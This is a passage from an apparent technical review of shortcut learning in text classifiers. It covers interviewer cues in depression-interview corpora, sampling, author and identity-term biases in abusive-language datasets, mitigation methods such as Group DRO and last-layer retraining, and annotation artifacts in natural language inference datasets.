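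Longformer gave the opposite result on that test set, scoring 0.68 with the participant's words and 0.53 with Ellie's. The participant's version found 7 of the 14 depressed participants and Ellie's version found 3, while each wrongly flagged five controls. Ellie's version classified 31 of the 47 people correctly, fewer than the 33 it would have got right by labelling everyone a control. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that takes context into account may be less prone to the shortcut. But the same model scored higher with Ellie's words on E-DAIC's test set, and the difference on DAIC-WOZ is only four errors. Even if the two versions disagreed on only those four interviews, the case most favourable to the participant's version, a split this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

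Repeating the experiment also changed the result. In 2024, Longformer scored 0.84 with Ellie's words and 0.72 with the participant's. In 2026, largely the same researchers got 0.73 and 0.71 on the same development interviews, which reduced the advantage of Ellie's words from 0.12 to 0.02. Ishikawa and Duke found similar instability across 96 model configurations on E-DAIC. The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the official test set, and the one that ranked first on the test set ranked forty-first in cross-validation.

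The development scores and heatmaps together are good evidence that Ellie's lines contain information about the label. They do not show that her lines are more informative than the participant's, or how much her follow-ups contribute to the scores of published detectors that use both speakers' lines. Measuring that contribution would require an experiment that changes only the follow-ups, which neither study attempted.

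### Why matching the participants did not help

The ANDROIDS result is much firmer. Longformer's scores of 0.98 and 0.79 correspond to about 2 and 24 errors in 116 interviews, a far larger difference than chance would produce. Yet ANDROIDS is the corpus with the most carefully chosen controls.

Matching the patients and controls on age, gender and education prevents a model from telling them apart by, say, the vocabulary of older people. But it does not control the interviewer's behaviour, which can still differ between the groups. The interviewer probably knew which group each person belonged to, since the patients were in treatment and the controls came by word of mouth. Tao and colleagues mention no attempt to conceal this from the interviewer.

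The paper's figures suggest that the interviewer did behave differently with the two groups. Subtracting the participant's speaking time from the length of the recording leaves an average of 22 seconds for the depressed participants and 60 seconds for the controls. The paper reports no significant difference in the length of whole recordings, but this appears to be a mistake. Its averages and standard deviations (199 ± 99 seconds for the depressed group and 268 ± 45 for the controls) imply a t statistic of about 5, which would almost never arise by chance.

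It is less clear what the interviewer-only models picked up. The heatmaps highlight questions about family, work and how the person had spent the last week. Everyone was supposed to get the same questions, and none of these is a follow-up about therapy. The interviewer may have phrased them differently for patients, skipped some, or prompted the controls more. A baseline using only the amount of interviewer text would show how much of the 0.98 comes from length, but Watawana and colleagues did not report one.

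Some of the signal may even come from the transcription. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for the participants, so Watawana and colleagues treated the audio between the participant's turns as the interviewer's and ran a speech recogniser on it. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's line is "Thanks for watching!" Ellie is very unlikely to have said this, and speech recognisers are known to invent such phrases from silence or noise. If depressed people pause differently, their pauses could therefore change the text attributed to the interviewer. The researchers acknowledge that errors in transcription and in separating the speakers may affect the comparison. DAIC-WOZ does not have this problem because it has manual transcripts of both speakers.

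Negative examples matched for this cue would have to come from similar conversations as well as similar people. The interviewer could ask everyone the same questions in the same words, without knowing who was a patient. In a corpus with follow-up questions, developers could look for controls who had been in therapy and were therefore asked the same questions as the depressed participants. ANDROIDS has no such people, because Tao and colleagues chose controls who had never had mental health problems.

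### Is a follow-up question incidental to depression?

Ellie asks a follow-up about therapy when a participant has said something relevant to depression, whereas the timestamp in the scam example had nothing to do with fraud. A clinician would want to know about an earlier diagnosis, and a detector could reasonably use it too. The follow-ups would probably remain informative if a clinic used Ellie with the same script and the same kinds of patients.

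But the detector would add little in that clinic. Ellie's program, or its operator, already has the answer that triggered the follow-up question, and a form with one checkbox could collect it more easily. Burdisso and colleagues want detectors to learn the language and behaviour that indicate depression, so relying on the follow-up is a shortcut even where it works.

The detector would stop working on a different population. Screening is most useful for people whose depression nobody has noticed, and they have no diagnosis or therapy for Ellie to ask about. In the example with made-up numbers, the detector would miss every one of them. It would also flag people who had recovered, because the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks, while Ellie asks about the past in general. In a clinic where everyone is in therapy, Ellie would ask every patient the follow-up, so the detector would flag them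 all.

The detector would also be less reliable with a different interviewer, because some clinicians ask everyone about therapy and others never do. A revised script could change the detector's output even if the patients gave the same answers.

Tests on other corpora show that such detectors can transfer badly, but not why. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a published detector that processes each question together with its answer. It was built for CMDC, a Chinese corpus, and had an F1 of about 0.95 on held-out participants from that corpus. On MODMA, another Chinese corpus, its macro-F1 was 0.27 and its AUC 0.67, so it still ranked participants somewhat better than chance, but its threshold was badly wrong. A detector for ANDROIDS that combined speech and text scored 0.96 on that corpus and 0.24 on E-DAIC. Its text component was built for Italian, so its failure on English is weak evidence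 about the role of interviewers. The two Chinese corpora share a language, but they may differ in their questions, patients and definition of depression.

### Removing the interviewer's turns

Watawana and colleagues suggest giving the model only the participant's turns. This is easy to do and stops the model from using the questions directly, but it also removes context. One E-DAIC participant says "yes I have" and then "almost 2 years now". Without the questions, a reader can't tell that this person was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder almost two years ago. *HiMA-MDD* (2026), a system in which language models rate individual symptoms, keeps each question with its answer for its assessment.

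Ishikawa and Duke's results on E-DAIC suggest roughly how much context may help. A general-purpose language model that read both speakers, without training on the corpus, had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.647 for a smaller model trained on the participants' words. The larger model could not have learned from E-DAIC's labels that certain follow-ups go with depression, although it could still infer from a follow-up what the participant had said. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions, because the models also differed in size, training and transcripts. Running the same language model with and without Ellie's lines would be a fairer test.

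The formula suggests a compromise in which developers could keep only the questions that every participant received. The presence of these questions cannot separate the classes, but they still give context for the answers that follow. However, semi-structured interviews may contain few such questions, and the answers to the deleted follow-up questions would still lack context.

The interviewer's questions still shape the participant's answers after the interviewer's words are removed. If Ellie asks about therapy, the participant will talk about therapy, and a model can pick up the topic from the answer. Ishikawa and Duke tested how strongly models respond to such passages by comparing parts of the same person's interview that had a lot of talk about symptoms with parts that had little. A model trained on text gave the symptom-heavy parts a 0.42 higher probability of depression on average,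 while a model trained on sound gave both nearly the same score. Ishikawa and Duke note that this signal may still be valid, since talk of symptoms matters clinically, but it may depend on which topics the interviewer raised.

Even the timing of the conversation can reflect the interviewer's choices. Kang and colleagues left out Ellie's words because of the earlier findings, but they used her turns to calculate 24 timing measures, such as turn length and the delay before an answer. A simple classifier using only these measures scored 0.63 on the test set, the same as their model of the participant's words. Slow responses are a known sign of depression, so the classifier may be detecting a real symptom. But the length of Ellie's turns depends on which lines her operator chose, and the researchers propose repeating the test with the participant's timing alone.

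## Abusive-language detectors and how their examples were collected

Websites use abusive-language detectors to find insults, threats and hateful remarks in users' comments. As in the depression corpora, both classes in the training data usually come from the same source. But abuse is rare, so researchers have to search for it, and the search affects the topics of both the harmless and the abusive examples.

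Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A popular dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016 has about 5,700 abusive tweets among 16,165. To find that many by random sampling, annotators would have had to read between 190,000 and 5.7 million tweets.

Some researchers start with a random sample and add comments that are more likely to be abusive, such as those by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. Others look only where they expect abuse. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 words and phrases, and another group chose Facebook pages on topics that tend to attract abuse.

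Harmless tweets collected by the same keyword search as abusive ones are not fully matched negatives, because some search terms bring in more abuse than others. In the Waseem data, "WomenAgainstFeminism" correlated with abuse and "gamergate" with its absence, so the search terms helped predict the label. The search also left out nearly all ordinary tweets, which would be most of what a detector on Twitter has to judge.

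### Football as a sign of sexism

Waseem and Hovy's search returned many tweets about women in sport, particularly about whether women should commentate on football, and many of these were sexist. Wiegand and his co-authors ranked the words in the dataset by how much more often they occurred in abusive tweets than chance would predict. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter dataset that was closer to a random sample, the top ten were almost all swear words, slurs and insults.

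Researchers trained a classifier on the Waseem data and tested whether it used the words "football" and "sport" by giving it 500 randomly chosen tweets that mentioned either one. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so it must have flagged at least two thirds of the harmless ones. In the formula for the ideal detector, "football" gets a large weight because it is rare among the sampled negatives, even though it is common in harmless tweets elsewhere.

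Removing the cues lowered the macro-F1 on the original dataset only modestly, from 80.5% to 76.3% without the 17 search terms, and to 74.7% without 25 topic words that seemed unrelated to abuse. The researchers picked those 25 from the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, so other topic words probably remained.

They also trained the same kind of classifier on each of six datasets, most of them named after their first author, and tested each version on the other five. The last column of the table shows the average of those five scores.

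| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Abusive texts with a known abusive word | Macro-F1 on the same dataset | Average macro-F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Random, enriched | 76.9% | 88.2% | 69.7% |
| Founta | Twitter | Random, enriched | 75.9% | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| Razavi | Various | Random, enriched | 64.7% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Warner | Various | Focused | 51.3% | 71.8% | 54.9% |
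| Waseem | Twitter | Focused | 44.4% | 80.5% | 58.4% |
| Kumar | Facebook | Focused | 32.7% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

Most of the abuse in the Waseem data is implicit, using stereotypes or sarcasm but no abusive words. Implicit abuse should be hard to detect, yet the classifier scored almost as well on this data as on datasets full of swearing. Its score fell by 22 points on other datasets, the largest drop of the six.

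The table is weaker evidence about sampling than the football test. Classifiers trained on the enriched random samples also lost about 18 points on average, mainly on the three focused datasets. The datasets come from different websites, define abuse differently and vary in how much of the abuse is implicit, and any of these differences could lower a score.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly sampled tweets that contain the suspicious words. Most of these tweets would be harmless, so "football" would become more common among the negative examples and the classifier would give it less weight. They did not test this, and they warn that the Waseem data contain many more such words beyond the obvious ones.

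### A few people wrote most of the abuse

One author wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem data, and two authors wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising these people's style or favourite subjects.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a copy of the dataset from which some tweets had disappeared. One person had written 44% of the sexist tweets in it, and another had written 96% of the racist ones. By the paper's figures, a program that recognised only these two people and called all other tweets harmless would be right about 88% of the time.

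Arango and her co-authors then re-examined two systems that had reported F1 scores above 90% on this dataset. In both, test data had leaked into training. Pinkesh Badjatiya and colleagues had used the labels of the test tweets when learning numerical representations of words. Sweta Agrawal and Amit Awekar had made extra copies of the hateful tweets before dividing the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Arango and her co-authors corrected these errors and then divided the data so that no user appeared in both sets.

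| Test on the Waseem data | Badjatiya's system, macro-F1 | Agrawal and Awekar's system, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Test data kept out of training | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| No user in both training and test | 43.9% | 34.9% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it combines racist and sexist tweets into one class. Still, the systems found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets by new users. They could score this low even if they had learned more than how to recognise authors. If one person wrote nearly all the racist tweets, the data contain few examples of racism beyond that person's subjects and prejudices, and a detector may miss tweets by another racist who writes about something else.

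The researchers tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from another Twitter collection. With users still separated, the macro-F1 rose to 78.4% and 75.8%. But they added no harmless tweets from the other collection, which its creators had gathered using a list of hate-speech terms. The repair reduced the author cue but introduced a source cue like the one in the grooming corpus.

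The results on a third dataset also suggest that the repair had a drawback. Afterwards, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21% for both systems to 52.8% for Badjatiya's and 62.3% for Agrawal and Awekar's. Arango and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but the false-positive rates rose from 4% to 58% and from 6.5% to 67.5%, respectively. Since 42% of the tweets in this dataset are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59% for the hateful class. Macro-F1, which also counts the harmless class, improved by only 4 and 7 points.

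### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Words for groups of people often appear in insults, so a detector can learn to treat the words themselves as abusive. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a detector trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The detector gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

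The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly 9.6% of the comments were toxic, about 58% of those containing "gay" must have been toxic, and the word was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in the others. If the presence of "gay" were the only information available about a comment, an ideal detector would therefore flag it. "Homosexual" and "queer" were also overrepresented in toxic comments, while "atheist" was about as common in them as in comments overall.

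The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, each containing one or more of the affected terms. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic texts among those containing it down to the overall level. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. A control model received the same number of randomly chosen passages from the articles.

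They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. One harmless template introduces the speaker as a member of a group and invites questions, while a toxic one expresses hatred of the group. They added up the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall false-positive rate, and did the same for false negatives.

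| Model | Sum of gaps in false positives | Sum of gaps in false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| Passages with identity terms added | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

The gaps in false positives shrank by 29%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. There were 51 identity terms, and the gap for each is at most 1, so one model's gaps can add up to at most 51. The published sums are higher than that, so they probably cover all ten training runs of each model. In that case, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

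In the control, adding more encyclopedia text alone did not help, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the new passages. The passages matched the toxic comments in vocabulary and length but not in source, so the network could have learned that "gay" is harmless only in encyclopedic prose. The improvement on the test sentences, which read more like conversation, suggests that the network learned something more general. But these artificial sentences are simpler than real comments, and large gaps remained.

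In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries and found that the services still often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, but missed hateful messages in coded language. Outsiders generally cannot inspect the services' training data, so the audit cannot trace these errors to a particular choice of negative examples.

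### Dialect and the annotators' judgement

Detectors can also treat a dialect as a sign of abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets labelled tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. The two groups of tweets may differ in content, so a higher rate of flagging does not necessarily mean a higher rate of error.

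Sampling could produce this pattern. Researchers who search for slurs and swear words will find both hostile and friendly uses, but the proportions may differ from those in ordinary conversation. Two of the words most strongly associated with abuse in the Founta data are variants of a racial slur that many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility. If the sample contains too few of these friendly uses, adding more tweets in the dialect would help.

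But the annotators may also have labelled the friendly uses as abusive. In that case, collecting more tweets would not help, because annotators would mislabel those too. A test set labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem either, since a detector that reproduced their mistakes would score perfectly.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on existing datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. They also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when made aware that it was in African-American English. The tweets were the same, so sampling cannot explain the difference between the annotators' labels. The experiment shows that labelling contributes to the bias, but not how much of the models' error comes from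 labelling and how much from sampling.

### Training against a known shortcut

Developers who cannot collect better negative examples can change how the detector learns from the ones they have. Researchers often test such methods on CivilComments, the collection of online comments that Puli and colleagues used in their experiments on shortcuts. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the collection, with labels for the identities that comments mention.

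The usual test covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Black, White, Christian, Muslim and other religions. The comments that mention each identity are split into a toxic group and a harmless group. Researchers measure a detector's accuracy on each of the 16 groups and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. A detector can have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy, especially since only about 8% of the comments are toxic.

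Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives small groups little influence. If 99% of the examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other 1% have a loss of 2, the average is only 0.12. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

maximum over groups g of [ (1 / n_g) × sum of the losses in group g ]

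where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. In this example, the objective is 2, so training has to improve the small group before anything else. The method needs a group label for every training example. On CivilComments, researchers usually apply it to four groups, according to whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the identities, because the method does not allow for overlapping groups.

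Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training data, because the training loss is then close to zero even in the worst group. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that Group DRO needed either early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. With these, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

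Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, wanted to avoid labelling the groups in the training data. They first train a detector for a limited time and collect the training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a new detector that minimises

λ × (sum of the losses on those examples) + (sum of the losses on all other examples)

where λ is a number greater than 1. A briefly trained detector tends to learn the easy cue first, so its errors should include many examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. On CivilComments, the errors included 96.9% of the training examples in the worst group. But that group made up only 7.8% of the errors, so most of the extra weight went to other comments.

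Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a smaller validation set, which developers use to choose λ and the length of the first training run. If they choose these settings by average accuracy instead, much of the benefit disappears. On photographs of birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally and then discard its last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a decision. They fit a new last layer, a linear classifier much like a probe, on a small set in which all groups are equally large, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The small set comes from the validation data and needs group labels.

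| Method | Group labels needed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 92.1–92.6% | 55.6–57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for choosing settings | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for choosing settings and training | 87.2% | 70.1% |

All three methods reach about 70% accuracy on the worst group, roughly what Puli and colleagues reached by changing the loss. They differ more in average accuracy. Just Train Twice loses about one point, and last-layer retraining loses about five.

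### What the improvement on CivilComments measures

Much of this improvement may have little to do with identity terms. Liu and colleagues mention that balancing the toxic and harmless classes gives about the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO on this dataset. Balancing only shifts all the scores together, so giving more weight to toxic comments makes a detector flag more comments of every kind, including harmless ones.

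This could raise the lowest group score only if the lowest group consisted of toxic comments that the detector had missed. The worst group under ordinary training was therefore probably toxic comments about some identity, rather than harmless comments like the ones Dixon's detector flagged. Developers would need the false-positive rate for harmless comments about each identity to learn whether people can mention being gay without having their comments removed, because a higher worst-group accuracy does not show this.

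### When the shortcut changes the features

Last-layer retraining can work only if the network has already learned the features it needs, even if it ignored them in its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence that image networks do learn them. A network trained on birds with mostly matching backgrounds got only 73.8% right in its worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which each image showed a digit above a photograph. A new last layer could recover most of the information about the photograph when the digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, but much less when the digit always agreed.

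Shortcuts in text may be harder to fix by retraining only the last layer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) planted a cue in a balanced sample of CivilComments by removing every harmless training comment that contained the word "people". They trained RoBERTa on the rest and compared the words whose representations were closest to that of "people" before and after training. Before training, these included "women", "things" and "citizens". Afterwards, they were mostly insults and swear words. Training had changed the network's representation of the word itself, so a new last layer would have trouble separating "people" from genuine signs of abuse.

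Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 50.3% on comments that contained the planted word, about the same as guessing. Retraining the last layer raised this to 75.0% with a small unbiased sample and 78.0% with one 20 times as large. A model trained entirely on unbiased data reached 82.2%, so last-layer retraining recovered between 77% and 87% of the lost accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) likewise report in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts. Their study included medical data.

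Chew and colleagues did slightly better by penalizing changes to the network. The penalty was the sum of the squared differences between each parameter and its value before training on the comments. This kept the meaning of "people" closer to the original and gave an accuracy of 80.9% without any unbiased training data. The method assumes that the original language model does not already associate the word with abuse. The researchers also compared different penalty strengths on product reviews with a planted cue, which a developer could not have done without knowing the cue.

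The same drift happened without a planted cue. After training on the unaltered comments, the words nearest to "gay" and "black" included insults and the names of other groups. The words nearest to "Canada" had previously been other countries, but now they included insults and group names too. Nobody had labelled comments about Canada as a group, so neither Group DRO nor a balanced last layer would have protected them. The researchers found this cue by ranking words by how much their neighbours changed, and human judges agreed that half of the top ten were irrelevant to toxicity.

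As with the grooming corpus, extra weight cannot make up for missing examples, such as harmless tweets about football in the Waseem data. None of these methods can correct wrong labels either. If annotators marked friendly tweets in African-American English as abusive, Group DRO with dialect as a group would train the detector to reproduce that mistake more accurately.

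## Inference models and the false statements that annotators wrote

Ordinary users wrote the comments in the abuse datasets, and researchers only chose which ones to collect. For the largest datasets in natural language inference, the task MNLI covers, researchers paid workers to write examples of every class, and the workers' writing habits became cues to the class.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers have treated the task as a broad test of language understanding, because question answering and summarisation require similar judgements.

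The SNLI dataset (Stanford Natural Language Inference) has about 550,000 such pairs. Workers read captions of Flickr photos and, for each caption, wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock (true), that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (possible), and that she was not taking money for them (false). MNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

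A model that reads only the premises can do no better than chance, because each premise comes with all three labels. The hypotheses can contain clues to the label, because the worker wrote each one with its label in mind.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Two groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, as later researchers trained depression detectors on the interviewer's lines alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a recurrent neural network.

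| Dataset | Always choosing the most common label | Word counts, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The neural network's MNLI scores come from development data and the others from test data.)

Gururangan and colleagues attribute these results to shortcuts that workers used to write quickly. To write a true sentence, workers generalised, replacing a dog with an animal or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they negated something or said that the people in the photo were asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "nobody", all in contradictions. "Asleep" occurred 43 times, 91%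 of them in contradictions. "Cat" occurred 49 times, 84% of them in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. In their example, which described two dogs running through a field, the true sentence referred to "animals outdoors" and the possible one added "to catch a stick".

A hypothesis's length also helped predict its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments. Even the most revealing words were fairly rare, so the classifiers must have combined many small cues.

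Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets. SNLI and MNLI were the only two in which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label, and on these the network beat always guessing the most common label by 35 and 20 points, respectively. It gained nothing over that baseline on four of the other eight datasets. Two of those four were SICK and MPE, in which the hypotheses came from altered or simplified captions and people labelled the pairs afterwards. The network gained between 4 and 21 points on the remaining four, so writing hypotheses to fit a label is not the only source of such cues.

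One of these four, FN+, shows that generating negatives mechanically can also make them easy to recognise. Its negatives came from replacing a word in the premise with one that was not a paraphrase, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The network had apparently learned to recognise ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers checked samples of 50 by hand, only 20% of the negatives that the network labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 88% of the positives it labelled correctly.

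On another dataset, SPR, the network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that read both sentences. But some of its success reflected facts about the world. It correctly classified a statement that experts in a news story were sentient as true, and a statement that a campaign was sentient as false. A good reader would make the same guess, so it is hard to call this cue an accident of data collection.

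### Word overlap and the HANS challenge set

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect cues that lie in the relation between the sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three such cues in models trained on MNLI. Each is a rule of thumb for answering "entailment":

| Rule | Mistake it leads to | MNLI pairs that fit the rule | MNLI pairs that break it |
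|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

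The figures for the first rule include those for the other two. About a third of the pairs in MNLI are entailments, so complete overlap must be about 17 times as common among entailments as among the other pairs. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could keep the overlap rule and learn to answer "contradiction" in this situation.

McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. A model that relies on the rules will get nearly all of the entailments right and nearly all of the others wrong. Four models of different designs showed this pattern, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI itself. In most cases the models got less than 10% of the pairs that broke a rule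 right, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis misassigned their roles, but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

The models might have failed because the sentences were odd, so the researchers also tested people. Three linguists got 97% right, and 95 online workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that such workers had achieved on MNLI. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain why the models erred in one direction. Earlier tests had shown that BERT could identify subjects and objects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information.

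Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, fixed most of the errors. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same (84.4% against 84.1%). But the added pairs could also introduce new shortcuts. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT got 0% on valid inferences from passive sentences. The added pairs still included many invalid inferences from passive sentences, so BERT had probably learned to reject any hypothesis paired with a passive premise.

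### From a cue in the data to a cue in use

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that inference models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They based this on a split of the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard pairs made up a third of the test set and accounted for two thirds of that model's errors.

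The same result limits how much the model can have depended on the hypothesis. The hard pairs were by definition the ones that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that followed the same cues and ignored the premise would have scored close to zero on them. The model scored 72.7%, so it must have used the premise. The hard pairs may also be harder for unrelated reasons, such as unusual vocabulary.

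*Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), by Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger, tests whether models trained on both sentences use the cues that partial-input baselines find. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes, they built counterfactuals by editing the premise and keeping the hypothesis, so the cues in the hypothesis stayed the same while the right answer could change. RoBERTa often followed the change in the premise, even though its training data was full of artifacts. A model can thus learn to use context even when it could have scored well without it, though the cues may still influence it.

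A dataset may also contain shortcuts when a partial-input model scores poorly. Suppose that every premise and every hypothesis contains one of two code words, each equally often, and that the hypothesis is true exactly when the codes match. A model that reads only one sentence gets 50%, while a model that compares the codes gets 100% without understanding either sentence. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Shi Feng and colleagues show such patterns in artificial and real data. In several of their SNLI examples, the hypothesis says that a boy is crying. It is false when the premise mentions a camera, because the children in those photos are smiling at it, and true otherwise. The hypotheses are nearly identical, so a model can't separate the two cases from them alone, but it can by combining "camera" in the premise with "crying" in the hypothesis. The overlap rules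 in MNLI also depend on both sentences. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in inference data and models, therefore warns against treating a chance-level score as proof of clean data.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to test whether a model uses a shortcut, including challenge sets such as HANS, edits to single inputs, and examples from annotators who wrote none of the training data and so do not share the training annotators' habits.

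Lifu Tu and colleagues helped explain why a model can rely less on a cue than its strength in the data would suggest. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) examined why models like BERT, which are first trained on large amounts of text, do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch. The pre-trained models' advantage came from generalising from the few training examples in which the cue pointed to the wrong label. When such examples were very scarce, they did as badly as models trained from scratch. This fits BERT's results on HANS, where it did better than simpler models on some sentence types but still failed completely on others.

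### Should any single word predict the label?

Behind these experiments is a disagreement about which correlations are spurious in the first place. Matt Gardner and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, summarise it: for any language task, no single feature should carry information about the label on its own, so every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. With K possible labels, the condition is

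p(y | x_i) = 1/K for every label y and every single feature x_i

where a feature is typically the presence of a word. If the labels are equally common, this means that each word occurs equally often in every class. Each word then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a model can predict the label only from combinations of words. The reasoning is that the meaning of a word depends on its context, so a person who understands the language would not decide from one word.

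Take a tiny language with four possible film reviews:

| Review | Verdict | Share in a balanced dataset | Share in a more natural dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | Favourable | 25% | 45% |
| "not good" | Unfavourable | 25% | 5% |
| "bad" | Unfavourable | 25% | 45% |
| "not bad" | Favourable | 25% | 5% |

The balanced dataset meets the condition. Half of the reviews with "good" and half of those with "not" are favourable, so a model has to use both words to do better than chance. In the natural dataset, 90% of the reviews with "good" are favourable. A model that checked only for "good" would be right 90% of the time and wrong on every review with "not".

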